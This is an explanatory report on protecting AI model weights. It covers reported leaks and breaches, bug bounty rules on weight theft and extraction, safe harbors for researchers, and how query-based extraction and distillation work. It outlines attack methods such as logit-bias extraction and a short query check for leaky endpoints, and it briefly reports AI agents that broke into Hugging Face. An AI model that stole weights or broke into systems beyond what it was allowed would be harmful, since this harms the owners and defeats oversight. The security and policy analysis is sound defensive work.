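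RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023, LLaMA's weights appeared online shortly after Meta began giving them to researchers who applied for access. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked, which its chief executive blamed on an employee of an early customer. In both cases, the developer had already given the files to outsiders, so no one had to break into its systems.

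No theft of a leading company's weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been publicly confirmed, though intruders did get other things. Davies (2026) wrote in *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report* in April 2026 that unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. People can use a model without having its weights.

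A month later, hackers took source code and internal repositories from Mistral, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). That entry in a database of AI incidents has an AI-written summary, so it is weak evidence for the details. In July, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later concluded that the agents were probably its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists internal datasets and several credentials among what the intruder reached. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

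The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* describes how an intruder got into OpenAI's online staff forum and took design details of its technology. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public, on the grounds that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public.

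The OpenAI intruder took ideas, which can be easier to steal than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some valuable know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### Whether a bounty has paid for access to weights

The Vertex AI flaw of 2026 is the most likely of these cases to have earned a bounty, because Unit 42 reported it through Google's Vulnerability Reward Program. Hadad gives the dates when Google received, rated and fixed it, but doesn't mention a payment. Wiz doesn't mention a reward for its work on Replicate either. None of these cases is a documented example of a company paying a bounty for finding a way to access model weights.

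That doesn't show that companies have never paid one. Bounty programmes often keep reports private, and finders may not be free to talk about them. Anthropic, for example, asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written confirmation. An award could also be hard to recognise, because companies usually pay for the underlying flaw. Google's description of the Vertex AI report, for instance, might refer only to a bucket name that let an attacker run code. But without published awards, outsiders can't check whether companies pay the advertised sums when someone finds a way to the weights.

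The cases also don't show that a bounty was necessary. Wiz and Unit 42 employ their researchers, and both companies gain publicity from the results. An independent researcher has no such employer and may depend more on the reward.

### What a bounty leaves out

RAND lists 38 ways of stealing model weights, in nine groups. The list is broader than break-ins, since it includes model extraction and distillation. Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 exclude many of these routes:

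| RAND's group | Routes | Examples | Under Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting unpatched software or flaws that nobody has reported | Allowed, except for widely publicised flaws with no patch or a very recent one |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Phishing, guessing passwords, using exposed passwords | Phishing and takeovers of other people's accounts excluded |
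| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws in encryption, deliberate backdoors | Not excluded |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings, less secure copies of the data | Not excluded |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, extraction, distillation | Software flaws allowed; extraction and distillation not mentioned |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, side channels | Not mentioned |
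| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, armed break-ins | Excluded |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised vendors or borrowed code | Dependency hijacking, which means taking over code that the company borrows, excluded |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates | Insider compromise excluded |

Physical access, human intelligence and social engineering make up 13 of the 38 routes, or about a third. Including supply-chain attacks would raise the share. However, the routes are not equally likely, so the count doesn't measure how much of the danger a bounty covers. For example, an armed break-in counts as one route, and all attacks that exploit a wrong setting together count as one route.

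The main exclusions are reasonable. A company that rewarded phishing would be paying strangers to deceive its employees, and nobody can harmlessly test a bribe or an armed break-in. The company can hire a team to test some of these routes under agreed limits, and it can reduce the insider risk by letting fewer people read the checkpoints. But because of the exclusions, a bounty gives outsiders no reason to look into the insider threat, which RAND's experts largely agreed was serious.

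The exclusions may also discourage reports of flaws that a company could easily fix. Suppose a researcher discovered that any employee's account could download every checkpoint. The company could fix this by changing some permissions, but exploiting it would take an insider or a stolen account, so a strict reading of the rules could leave the researcher without a reward. A flaw in another company's serving software, like those Wiz found in Triton, might earn very little. Anthropic offers $100, at its discretion, if it coordinates the report and the other company makes the fix.

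## What do bounty rules say about stolen weights and extracted models?

Anthropic's bounty covers flaws in its "infrastructure and code", and its May 2026 policy mentions neither weights nor extraction. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mozilla do mention them, each in different words. Someone who finds a way to obtain a whole checkpoint has a fair claim to a bounty under most of these rules. The wording matters more to someone who has learned only part of a model, or learned about it only from its answers.

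### Google's old and new rules

In October 2023, Google extended its bounty rules to AI products and gave model theft its own category. It accepted attacks that extract the "exact architecture or weights" of a confidential or proprietary model. It excluded attacks that recover them imprecisely, and all attacks on models that aren't confidential. Similarly, getting a model to repeat its training data qualified for a reward only if the data was sensitive and not public.

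Google's rules were ambiguous about architecture. They accepted exact architecture *or* weights, so an outsider who learned only the architecture seemed to qualify. But they excluded attacks that fail to extract "the architecture and weights" precisely, which could mean that the outsider needed both. Google also didn't explain how much of an architecture someone had to find, so it was unclear whether the hidden dimension, one of many facts about a design, would be enough.

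Google at first handled these reports in a programme for "abuse risks". Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguishes abuse risks from ordinary vulnerabilities, which a company fixes. An abuse risk often comes with a feature the company wants to keep, so the company limits how people use it. Google's example is a social network app that lets people check which of their contacts have accounts. Without a cap on lookups, a spammer could use the feature to build a large database of users.

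Query-based extraction fits that description well. Developers wanted the logit bias parameter, and the 2024 attack used it far more often than any developer would need to. A break-in fits it much less well, because nobody wants to keep a storage bucket readable by strangers.

By March 2025, Google was offering between $100 and $13,337 for most abuse reports. The sum depended on the attack's probability and its impact:

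- A report that rated high on both could earn up to $13,337.
- A report with high probability and medium impact, or the reverse, earned between about $3,134 and $5,000.
- A report with high probability and low impact earned $1,337.

Google judged probability partly by what an attacker needed beforehand. Query-based extraction should rate high on probability, since it takes only an account and some money. Its impact is harder to judge, because Google measured impact by privacy violations, financial loss, other harm to users and the number of users at risk. Customers lose nothing when a stranger works out the width of Gemini, Google's main model. Unless the panel counted Google's own losses, an extraction report might have earned only $1,337, though the panel could pay more for an unusually clever or severe finding.

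In October 2025, Google moved AI reports to a separate programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the exfiltration of model parameters among the attacks the programme accepts. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*, which excerpts a ZDNET article, describes the category as covering security problems that could let attackers steal "complete, confidential model parameters", with exposed Google APIs as the example. Miliani (2025), in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*, describes the parameters as complete, detailed and confidential.

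These accounts are second-hand, but they suggest three changes from 2023. The rules now require complete parameters rather than exact ones. They no longer mention architecture. The category also covers problems that could allow a theft, so a researcher apparently only has to show that the theft is possible.

Google's reported reward for model theft is low by the standards of its own programme. McDade (2025), in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, gives a maximum of $5,000 and groups model theft with phishing among the "smaller issues". Google pays up to $15,000 for reports of flaws that allow the theft of sensitive data, and up to $20,000 for those that allow "rogue actions", which are attacks that change a victim's account or data. One of Google's examples is a hidden instruction that makes its home assistant unlock a door.

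Bonuses for the quality and novelty of a report can raise the $20,000 reward to $30,000. If the same bonuses apply to model theft, a researcher could earn at most $7,500 for reporting it. That is still less than the $13,337 that Google's older rules offered for the most serious abuse reports.

### What else Google might pay for the same finding

A flaw that exposes weights may belong in a Google bounty programme other than the one for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google treats something as an AI issue only if interaction with a generative AI system is an integral part of it. Many ways to reach stored weights involve no such interaction. For instance, an attacker could exploit the Vertex AI flaw that Unit 42 reported in 2026 without prompting any model, because the flaw depended on who owned a storage bucket.

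Read literally, these conditions leave very little in the model theft category. Nobody has published a way to get a commercial model's complete parameters by querying it, and most break-ins would not count as AI issues. To qualify, an attacker would have to break in by querying an AI system, for example by tricking an AI assistant with access to Google's internal files into sending out a checkpoint. Google's example of exposed APIs suggests that the company reads the category more broadly, perhaps to cover an internal interface that returns parameters to anyone who finds it.

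A researcher may not have to choose the right category, however. Google said a single panel would review all reports and pay the highest reward available across its abuse and security tables. A report about stolen weights could therefore earn more than $5,000 if the underlying flaw qualified for a larger reward.

In November 2026, Google began offering $250,000 for flaws in the design of its cloud that give an attacker full administrative control (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*). That is 50 times the reported maximum for model theft. An attacker with that much control might be able to read any weights stored on the affected systems, but the reward doesn't depend on what those systems hold.

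Google's published totals don't show whether anyone has earned the model theft reward. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports more than $17 million in bounty payments for the year. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reports that $350,000 of that went to the new AI programme, and that AI-related reports earned $890,000 in total. Neither AI figure is broken down by type of finding.

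Google reportedly pays at most $5,000 for a way to steal a complete model. That is less than the roughly $5,700 it paid on average per AI report at an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, where it paid over $400,000 for a little more than 70 reports. Google may pay more at such events than it usually does, though.

Google's staff also describe the programme mainly as a way to protect users. In *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, an abstract for the DEF CON 34 security conference, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo give sensitive data exfiltration and rogue actions as examples of what it covers, but don't mention model theft.

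### Microsoft's severity scale

Google pays up to three times as much for stolen user data as for a stolen model, while Microsoft's severity ratings come close to reversing that order. Microsoft rates the extraction of a model's weights or architecture as Critical, its highest rating, if it classifies them as confidential or highly confidential. The rating is Important if the information is classified as "general", the middle level, and Low if it is public. Microsoft rates an attack as only Important if it makes a model reveal another user's confidential input or reconstructs confidential training data.

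However, Microsoft also gives its top rating, Critical, to some attacks on user data, such as hidden instructions that let an attacker take another person's data without that person clicking on anything. It therefore rates the theft of a confidential model as highly as the worst attacks on its customers, whereas Google ranks model theft with phishing.

Microsoft's severity scale does not set reward amounts. The company's security staff use it to sort reports and decide how serious they are, taking into account how easy a flaw is to exploit. A researcher with a Critical finding could earn a bounty only if a Microsoft bounty programme covers the affected product.

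The category applies only to information that someone infers from the model itself, for instance through the normal interface. An attacker must also be able to infer it with a "sufficient level" of confidence or accuracy, which Microsoft doesn't quantify. The 2024 attack on OpenAI's models would presumably meet that standard because it found the exact width of all five models, but NightVision's rougher estimates might not.

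Microsoft probably used "functionally equivalent" in its example to mean a copy that gives identical answers, because it cites Jagielski and colleagues for this category. Researchers have made such copies of small networks, but nobody has made one of a commercial language model. The example therefore probably doesn't cover ordinary distillation, which produces a model with roughly similar abilities. If it did, every successful distillation campaign against a confidential Microsoft model would expose a Critical vulnerability.

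### OpenAI's exception for research papers

OpenAI takes security reports through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes for others. OpenAI's November 2025 rules excluded all issues about the content of prompts and responses unless they had a further security impact that OpenAI could verify directly. The rules listed rewards of $200 to $6,500 per vulnerability and a maximum of $20,000, but these amounts may no longer be current.

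OpenAI's rules mention model weights once, outside the terms of its ordinary bounty. OpenAI may "in some very limited cases" reward academic research on model safety, the disclosure of model weights, training data and related concerns. Researchers send these papers to a separate email address. OpenAI doesn't specify an amount or explain which cases qualify.

The exception suits work like that of Carlini and colleagues, who presented a general method with proofs, measurements and possible defences. It is less suited to a typical bounty hunter, who might find a single endpoint that returns too many log-probabilities. OpenAI can fix a specific flaw like that quickly, so the hunter would do better to submit it through Bugcrowd. They would then have to argue two uncertain points, that the numbers in a response are different from its "content" and that learning a model's width counts as a security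 impact.

Bounty rules are easier to apply to weights that someone reaches by breaking in. A flaw in OpenAI's storage or serving software has nothing to do with what a model writes, so it would go through the ordinary bounty if it affected a system within scope. Most reports get their first rating from Bugcrowd's taxonomy, a standard list of flaws and priorities. OpenAI can then raise or lower the priority and the reward at its discretion, and it pays nothing for reports in the lowest class, P5 or "informational". OpenAI also runs a Safety Bug Bounty with separate rules.

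Anthropic's policy doesn't mention weights, which has a similar practical effect. A researcher who finds a way into the systems that hold Claude's weights can report an infrastructure flaw, but no category covers learning something about Claude from its answers. Anthropic excludes issues with "model content and responses", and its examples are jailbreaks, harmful text and hallucinations. Extraction doesn't resemble any of these, so the policy neither accepts nor clearly excludes it. The policy text also doesn't give a maximum reward.

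### Mozilla's offer for other companies' models

The highest advertised reward specifically for weights comes from 0DIN, a programme run by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, though Mozilla owns none of the leading models. As of June 2026, 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $15,000 for "extracting or deducing" a model's parameters and architecture. Its next-highest reward for an attack on a model is $5,000, for planting harmful or misleading material in the data the model reads or produces. Getting a model to break its safety rules earns between $500 and $1,000.

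Mozilla's offer covers 41 named models and products from 14 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and X. A researcher who obtained the parameters of Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore apply to Mozilla for $15,000 or to Google for a reported $5,000.

"Deducing" is the broadest verb in any of these rules. It covers parameters that an outsider works out from a model's answers, without a break-in. 0DIN rates such findings as Severe, its highest level, and argues that someone with the parameters could clone a model's performance and study its structure for weaknesses. However, 0DIN's example is a break-in to the servers that run the model. Mozilla can offer money for such a report, but it can't authorize anyone to break into OpenAI's servers.

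A bounty program may also list a reward that no one can earn. 0DIN offers $100 for extracting a system prompt but marks that category as not applicable for every model on its list, so the $100 seems to be unavailable. In the weights category, it marks only BLOOM as not applicable, and BLOOM's developer, BigScience, published that model's weights.

0DIN matches its categories to entries in public lists of AI security risks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, had a separate entry for "Model Theft" in its 2023–24 list for language models, in tenth place. In the 2025 list, tenth place went to "Unbounded Consumption", which covers attacks that overwhelm a service with requests that use a lot of computing power. 0DIN gives a matching 2025 entry for each of the other five categories on its page, but only the 2023–24 entry for weights. It also matches weights to "Full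 ML Model Access" in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the parts of each set of rules that apply to weights and extraction.

| Rules and date | What is covered | What is excluded | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2023 | Exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | Imprecise extraction; models that aren't confidential | $13,337 for any abuse report, in the rules of March 2025 |
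| Google, October 2025 | Complete, confidential parameters | Jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues as such | $5,000 for model theft, as McDade reported |
| Microsoft's severity scale | Architecture or weights inferred through the model itself | Inferences that aren't accurate enough; theft by other routes has its own categories | No sums; rated Critical for confidential models |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Flaws in systems within scope; in very limited cases, academic research on disclosure of weights | Content of prompts and responses, unless there is a verifiable security impact | $20,000 for any report; no sum for weights |
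| Anthropic, May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code; weights and extraction not named | Model content and responses | None stated |
| 0DIN, June 2026 | Extracting or deducing parameters and architecture | BLOOM | $15,000 |

The rules that name weights rely on three tests, though no company applies all of them in the same words. The tests are how closely the recovered weights match the real ones (exactness), how much of the model the finding exposes (completeness), and whether the owner was keeping the model secret (confidentiality).

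### Exactness

Google's 2023 rules have the strictest version of this test. They clearly exclude estimates, such as NightVision's figures for depth and parameter count, or Nikolić's minimum sizes. Finlayson and colleagues' guess at the width of gpt-3.5-turbo would probably also have failed under a rule like Google's.

For weights, Google can't mean "exact" literally, because queries never determine a model's original numbers. A literal rule would exclude every query-based extraction of weights. A sensible panel would accept numbers that differ from the originals only in ways that don't affect the model's answers.

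Even weights stolen in a break-in could fail a literal test of precision. An attacker who copied them from a serving machine would often get a rounded version, which differs slightly from the original in almost every entry. That copy would work as well as the model customers pay for, so it would make no sense to call the theft imprecise.

The test is also hard for a researcher to check before submitting a report, because only the owner of a confidential model can confirm that an answer is correct. Carlini and colleagues relied on OpenAI to do so. If the company had not cooperated, they would have had good evidence from open models but no confirmation for the closed ones.

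This is a particular problem for 0DIN, because Mozilla can't look up the real parameters of GPT-5.5 or Claude. If someone submitted a complete set of weights, Mozilla could run them and compare the answers with the official API's. To check a single layer or a claimed number of dimensions, it would have to judge the method, repeat the queries, or ask the company that owns the model.

### Completeness

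This test appears in accounts of Google's 2025 rules. The best-known extraction attack recovers a model's last layer, and someone who did this could argue under the 2023 rules that they had some of the exact weights. Under the 2025 wording, they have almost none of what Google asks for, however precisely they recovered that layer.

A bounty rule that requires complete weights favours break-ins, because stored weights come as whole files, while every published query attack on a large language model recovers no more than the last layer. Without mentioning queries, such a rule could exclude almost everything they can reveal.

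The test doesn't always separate break-ins from queries, however. Unit 42 copied the adapters of fine-tuned models from Vertex AI, and an adapter is useless without the base model it modifies. It is unclear whether a stolen adapter counts as a complete set of parameters. It contains everything the customer added, and perhaps everything the customer would mind losing, but it is a small part of the full model.

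The other rules are more generous to partial findings. Microsoft requires enough accuracy but not the whole model. 0DIN asks for "a model's learned parameters and architectural details", which could mean all of them or some of them. If some are enough, a last layer that cost a few dollars to extract could earn $15,000, but otherwise it would earn nothing. Neither 0DIN nor Google publishes a scale of rewards for different amounts of a model.

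A partial finding can still lead a company to change its product. OpenAI and Google both restricted their APIs after the 2024 attack, even though it did not recover any model's complete parameters. Another reason Google probably wouldn't reward someone for repeating the attack today is that its earlier rules already excluded issues it knew about.

### Confidentiality

Google and Microsoft both reward or rate a finding according to whether the model was secret, and 0DIN does the same for BLOOM. In the clearest cases, this is because nobody should earn a bounty for extracting weights that anyone can download.

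0DIN's list marks weight disclosure as not applicable only for BLOOM, although Meta also published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and Scout. Under a literal reading, Mozilla would owe $15,000 to someone who downloaded a file from Meta's official page. The missing mark is probably an oversight, and no reviewer would pay such a claim.

A model can also be partly secret. OpenAI published the dimensions of GPT-3 in 2020 but never released the weights, so extracting the width of the largest GPT-3 model would reveal nothing confidential, but extracting its last layer would. Microsoft's scale can handle such cases because the rating depends on the classification of the extracted architecture or weights, which is more precise than considering only whether "the model" is confidential.

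Researchers usually develop extraction methods on open models, because they can check the results. A method that works on many open models is strong evidence of a weakness in closed models with the same kind of API, but under Google's 2023 rules, a researcher has to run the attack on the confidential model itself to earn a reward.

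## What may a researcher test, and what protects them?

Running an extraction attack on a confidential model usually breaks the terms of service, which commonly forbid reverse engineering, and the company can respond by closing the account or suing. But the same company's bug bounty invites outsiders to look for flaws, which often requires some reverse engineering. A researcher needs to know whether the bounty rules or the terms of service take precedence when they conflict.

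### Which document wins

OpenAI's November 2025 bounty rules authorize testing that complies with them. OpenAI also asks researchers to follow any other relevant agreements, but the bounty rules take precedence if they conflict. Its safe harbor, which gives researchers legal protection, also covers research on "model issues" such as jailbreaks, although its ordinary bounty pays nothing for them.

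The precedence clause helps a researcher only where the bounty policy allows something the terms of service forbid. If both forbid an act, the clause does not apply and the researcher has no defence.

Anthropic's May 2026 policy has no such clause. The company promises not to take legal action against anyone who makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy, and it alone decides whether they did. The promise doesn't mention accounts, so Anthropic could presumably close a researcher's account without breaking the promise. Researchers must also obey all applicable laws, and a company's promise not to sue doesn't bind anyone else.

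Other companies deal with the contract more explicitly. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers a safe harbor with a limited exemption for bounty work that violates certain restrictions in its site policies.

### Why the rules fit extraction badly

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules suit someone who finds a way into a system. A researcher who discovers that strangers can read a storage bucket can prove the flaw by listing a few file names and taking a screenshot, then stop without downloading a checkpoint.

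Query-based extraction is harder to stop early. Finding the width of one GPT-3.5 model took up to 40 million queries, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the whole projection matrix would take up to 400 million. Anthropic forbids researchers from disrupting its systems, for example by using tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic", but doesn't give a number. Over 30 days, 40 million queries average about 15 per second, which a large customer might well exceed. But a researcher who relied on that argument would depend on Anthropic's judgement of what counts as substantial.

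Anthropic's rule on data is a bigger obstacle. Researchers must not "exfiltrate, download, or otherwise retain any data" that they collect. Taken literally, this would stop them from saving the API's replies, and the calculation needs thousands of them. Anthropic probably means data that a flaw exposes, such as customers' conversations. Even then, keeping the recovered matrix would break the rule, because the matrix is part of the model.

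OpenAI's rules prohibit accessing or using data that belongs to others, including confidential OpenAI data. If a flaw exposes such data, the researcher must stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies. In an extraction attack, it is unclear when the researcher must stop, because they paid for each reply and no single reply is confidential. The confidential information appears only when they run a calculation on their own computer. The deletion rule is also hard to follow fully, because a researcher who deletes a matrix will still remember that the model is 1,536 dimensions wide.

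| Step in an extraction study | OpenAI, November 2025 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open an account | Own accounts only, unless OpenAI authorizes otherwise | Own accounts only, with a HackerOne email address and a label on every request |
| Send millions of queries | No limit stated, but no disrupting systems | No tools that generate substantial traffic |
| Work out the width or weights | No access to confidential OpenAI data | No more than the minimum needed to prove the flaw |
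| Keep the results | Delete all copies | Retain nothing |
| Publish | After OpenAI authorizes it, which it aims to do within 90 days | After written confirmation from Anthropic |

Anthropic also requires a working proof of concept, and may close theoretical reports that come from automated scanners or AI. For most flaws, a researcher can prove the problem exists while limiting the damage. This is harder in an extraction study, because the most convincing proof is the stolen layer itself.

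### How the 2024 attack got permission

Carlini and colleagues dealt with these problems by asking first. They write in their public account that they discovered the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They built a proof of concept in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and also several popular services that weren't, in case a variant of the attack worked there.

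Google changed its API after a standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers published their paper later that month.

The researchers got OpenAI's approval before they extracted the last layers of its models. OpenAI then helped them confirm the results, and they deleted all the data. The five OpenAI models in the study were the only production models they could get advance permission for. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, but the results don't include it, even though nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind.

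The agreement with OpenAI limited what the team could do and publish. To protect the weights, they did not extract the matrices of the three newer models. They published the sizes of ada, babbage and babbage-002 because OpenAI had retired those models, but withheld the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models. They also published the method, the costs and the possible defences, arguing that the flaw existed whether or not they reported it and that others were likely to find it because it was so simple.

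Deleting the data also limited what the team could learn. They devised the test that revealed LayerNorm in ada and babbage only after deleting the GPT-3.5 outputs, so they couldn't run it on those models.

Neither the paper nor the public account mentions a reward, though the researchers thank OpenAI in the acknowledgements for allowing the experiment. The work seems to qualify for OpenAI's exception for academic research on the disclosure of model weights, and OpenAI may have paid something without announcing it. But one author worked at OpenAI, which would have made a payment awkward. The best-known extraction finding therefore provides no evidence that bounties pay for extraction.

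It is also unclear how easily others could get the same permission. This team included well-known security researchers and an OpenAI employee, and OpenAI might have answered a stranger differently.

### The group that saw the leak as a feature

Finlayson and colleagues queried gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February 2024. OpenAI had known about the weakness since December but had not yet fixed it. The researchers' paper doesn't mention getting permission from OpenAI or warning it privately, though they may have done either. They published their estimate of the model's width, about 4,096, in the same month that Carlini's team withheld the exact widths of two related models.

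The overlap supports Carlini and colleagues' claim that others would find the flaw. It also shows that a company gains little by keeping a number out of one paper when customers can measure it themselves.

Finlayson and colleagues defended the leak as a tool for holding companies to account, because the subspace that a model's logits occupy identifies the model like a fingerprint. They tested a single output from a version of Pythia-70m, a small open model, saved partway through training. The output fitted that version's subspace but not those of the versions saved just before and after it, or of similar models. This check doesn't require knowing the prompt.

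An auditor could use this to catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, even if the company disguises the model with a hidden prompt. A negative result wouldn't clear the company, though, because even slight fine-tuning would shift the subspace and prevent detection.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the subspace of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $2,700 through an API that sometimes gave different answers to the same query, as OpenAI's did, and about $500 through a consistent one. They thought the benefits outweighed the harm to companies, because knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model. But they conceded that cheaper access to complete probabilities makes some known attacks more efficient, including attempts to copy a model's behaviour.

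A company can't offer this kind of audit and keep the width secret, because anyone who has the subspace can count its dimensions. The dispute is therefore about whether a customer's interest in knowing which model they are paying for outweighs a company's interest in hiding a few facts about its design. The stakes look modest on both sides, since most customers would never pay to run the check and the width alone gives a competitor little. The companies' case is stronger if the leak might help someone recover more layers, which nobody has done.

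A bug bounty's safe harbor gives little protection to an auditor who wants to tell the public that a company has swapped its model. Anthropic's safe harbor, for example, covers people who test its systems for the "sole purpose" of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them to Anthropic, which is not the auditor's purpose.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne, the company that hosts Anthropic's bounty, has tried to fill some of these gaps. HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI research on 20 January, alongside the one it has offered for ordinary security research since 2022. A company that adopts it makes four commitments:

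- It treats good-faith AI research on its systems as authorized.
- It does not take legal action over that research.
- It grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service.
- It supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorized work.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* protects research only on AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. It covers work such as probing a model's behaviour, bypassing its safety measures and looking for unintended outputs, but its examples don't include extraction. A researcher could argue that sending unusual queries and studying the replies probes the model's behaviour, but a company might reject that argument because the aim is to learn the model's parameters.

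Adopting the safe harbor also doesn't change a bounty's scope. A company could promise not to sue over jailbreaks and still refuse to pay for them, as OpenAI already does.

One reason for a separate standard is that US policy on hacking may not cover this work. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, 2026) that the department's language doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. For example, someone who studies why a model gives strange answers may not be looking for a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing.

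HackerOne recommends stronger protection for researchers than Anthropic offers. It advises companies not to decide unilaterally whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards. If a company and a researcher disagree, HackerOne says they should look to common practice in security research. Anthropic reserves the decision about good faith for itself. HackerOne sells bounty services and has a commercial interest in companies adopting its standard, but this advice favours researchers more than the companies that are its customers.

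It is not clear whether any leading AI company has adopted the AI safe harbor. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers, but neither the announcement nor CyberScoop names an adopter. Companies have to switch on the AI version, while new programmes get the older safe harbor by default. The fields for both are empty in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy, so the record is weak evidence either way. OpenAI's bounty runs on Bugcrowd, not HackerOne. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic replied to CyberScoop's questions.

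*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. Stanford HAI, which published the brief, says AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. The brief came out in February 2025, before HackerOne introduced its standard, but the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have published since then still don't clearly protect extraction research.

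### What a careful researcher can do today

Anyone can study extraction on an open model that runs on their own computer. They can send as many queries as they like, keep everything and check the results against the real weights.

On a commercial model, a researcher can look for places where the API returns more than it should. If an endpoint still accepts a logit bias and returns five log-probabilities, the researcher can work out the relative logits of 100 tokens for one prompt with 25 queries. This shows that the endpoint leaks what the 2024 attack needs, but it doesn't reveal the model's width. Finding the width takes more prompts than the model has dimensions.

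A report based on those 25 queries and a full extraction from an open model behind a similar API should satisfy a reasonable reviewer without breaking the rules on traffic or confidential data. The company could still call the report theoretical, or decide that the numbers are model output and therefore out of scope.

To go further, the researcher needs written permission for the particular experiment. It should specify the models, the number of queries, what the researcher may keep and for how long, and what they may publish. A general safe harbor doesn't settle these questions clearly enough to rely on. If another company hosts the model, the researcher may also need the host's permission, because the model's owner can't waive another company's contract.

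A researcher who finds the same weakness at several companies can usually tell all of them. Anthropic says it will never try to stop people from reporting similar flaws elsewhere, but it asks them not to discuss the flaw in its own systems until it agrees. If a company refuses permission for an extraction, the researcher can still publish results from open models. Readers can compare the method with the company's public API documentation and judge whether its models are vulnerable.

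## How do companies handle distillation by heavy querying?

A company may let a researcher extract one layer of a model for a paper, but it is much less likely to let a competitor train on the model's answers. A distiller opens accounts, asks questions and saves the replies, as many customers do, and doesn't need a security flaw. The company objects to how the distiller got the accounts or what they do with the replies, and it can't fix either by patching its software.

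### How one model learns from another

Distillation trains one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. The distiller first chooses prompts that exercise the skill they want the student to learn. For programming, these might be thousands of coding problems, many of them variations on one another. They send the prompts to the teacher, save the answers and filter out the bad ones. Software can run the teacher's code against tests or compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, and another model can score answers that are harder to check.

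In the simplest form of training, the student processes each prompt and gives a probability to every token of the saved answer. The error on each token is:

error = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

The error is 2.30 if the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 10%, 0.51 if it gave 60%, and zero if it gave 100%. The training software adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the total error, then repeats this over the whole set of answers. The student gradually becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written, including on similar prompts outside the training data.

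Log-probabilities make each answer more useful for training. If the teacher model gives a token a probability of 1.6%, that token would appear about once in 60 replies to the same prompt, but a single reply with log-probabilities could show the figure directly. Distillers who see only text make up for this by sending more prompts.

Distillation can use a small amount of data. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual training examples. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It already had 72 billion trained parameters, so the new examples only had to refine it.

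The teacher model can also write the student model's training tasks or grade its answers. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires many tasks and a reliable grader. According to Anthropic, some distillers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used it to grade answers against a rubric.

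### What the student gains

Companies distil their own models mainly to save money. Large models are expensive to run, so if a smaller one can learn to handle the same requests, the company pays once for the large model's answers and then serves customers at a lower cost. It can also train the smaller model on the large model's full probabilities and hidden reasoning, which outsiders rarely see.

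Outsiders who distill a company's model save money in a similar way. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use from one expensive query, because a team can keep a good answer and train on it many times.

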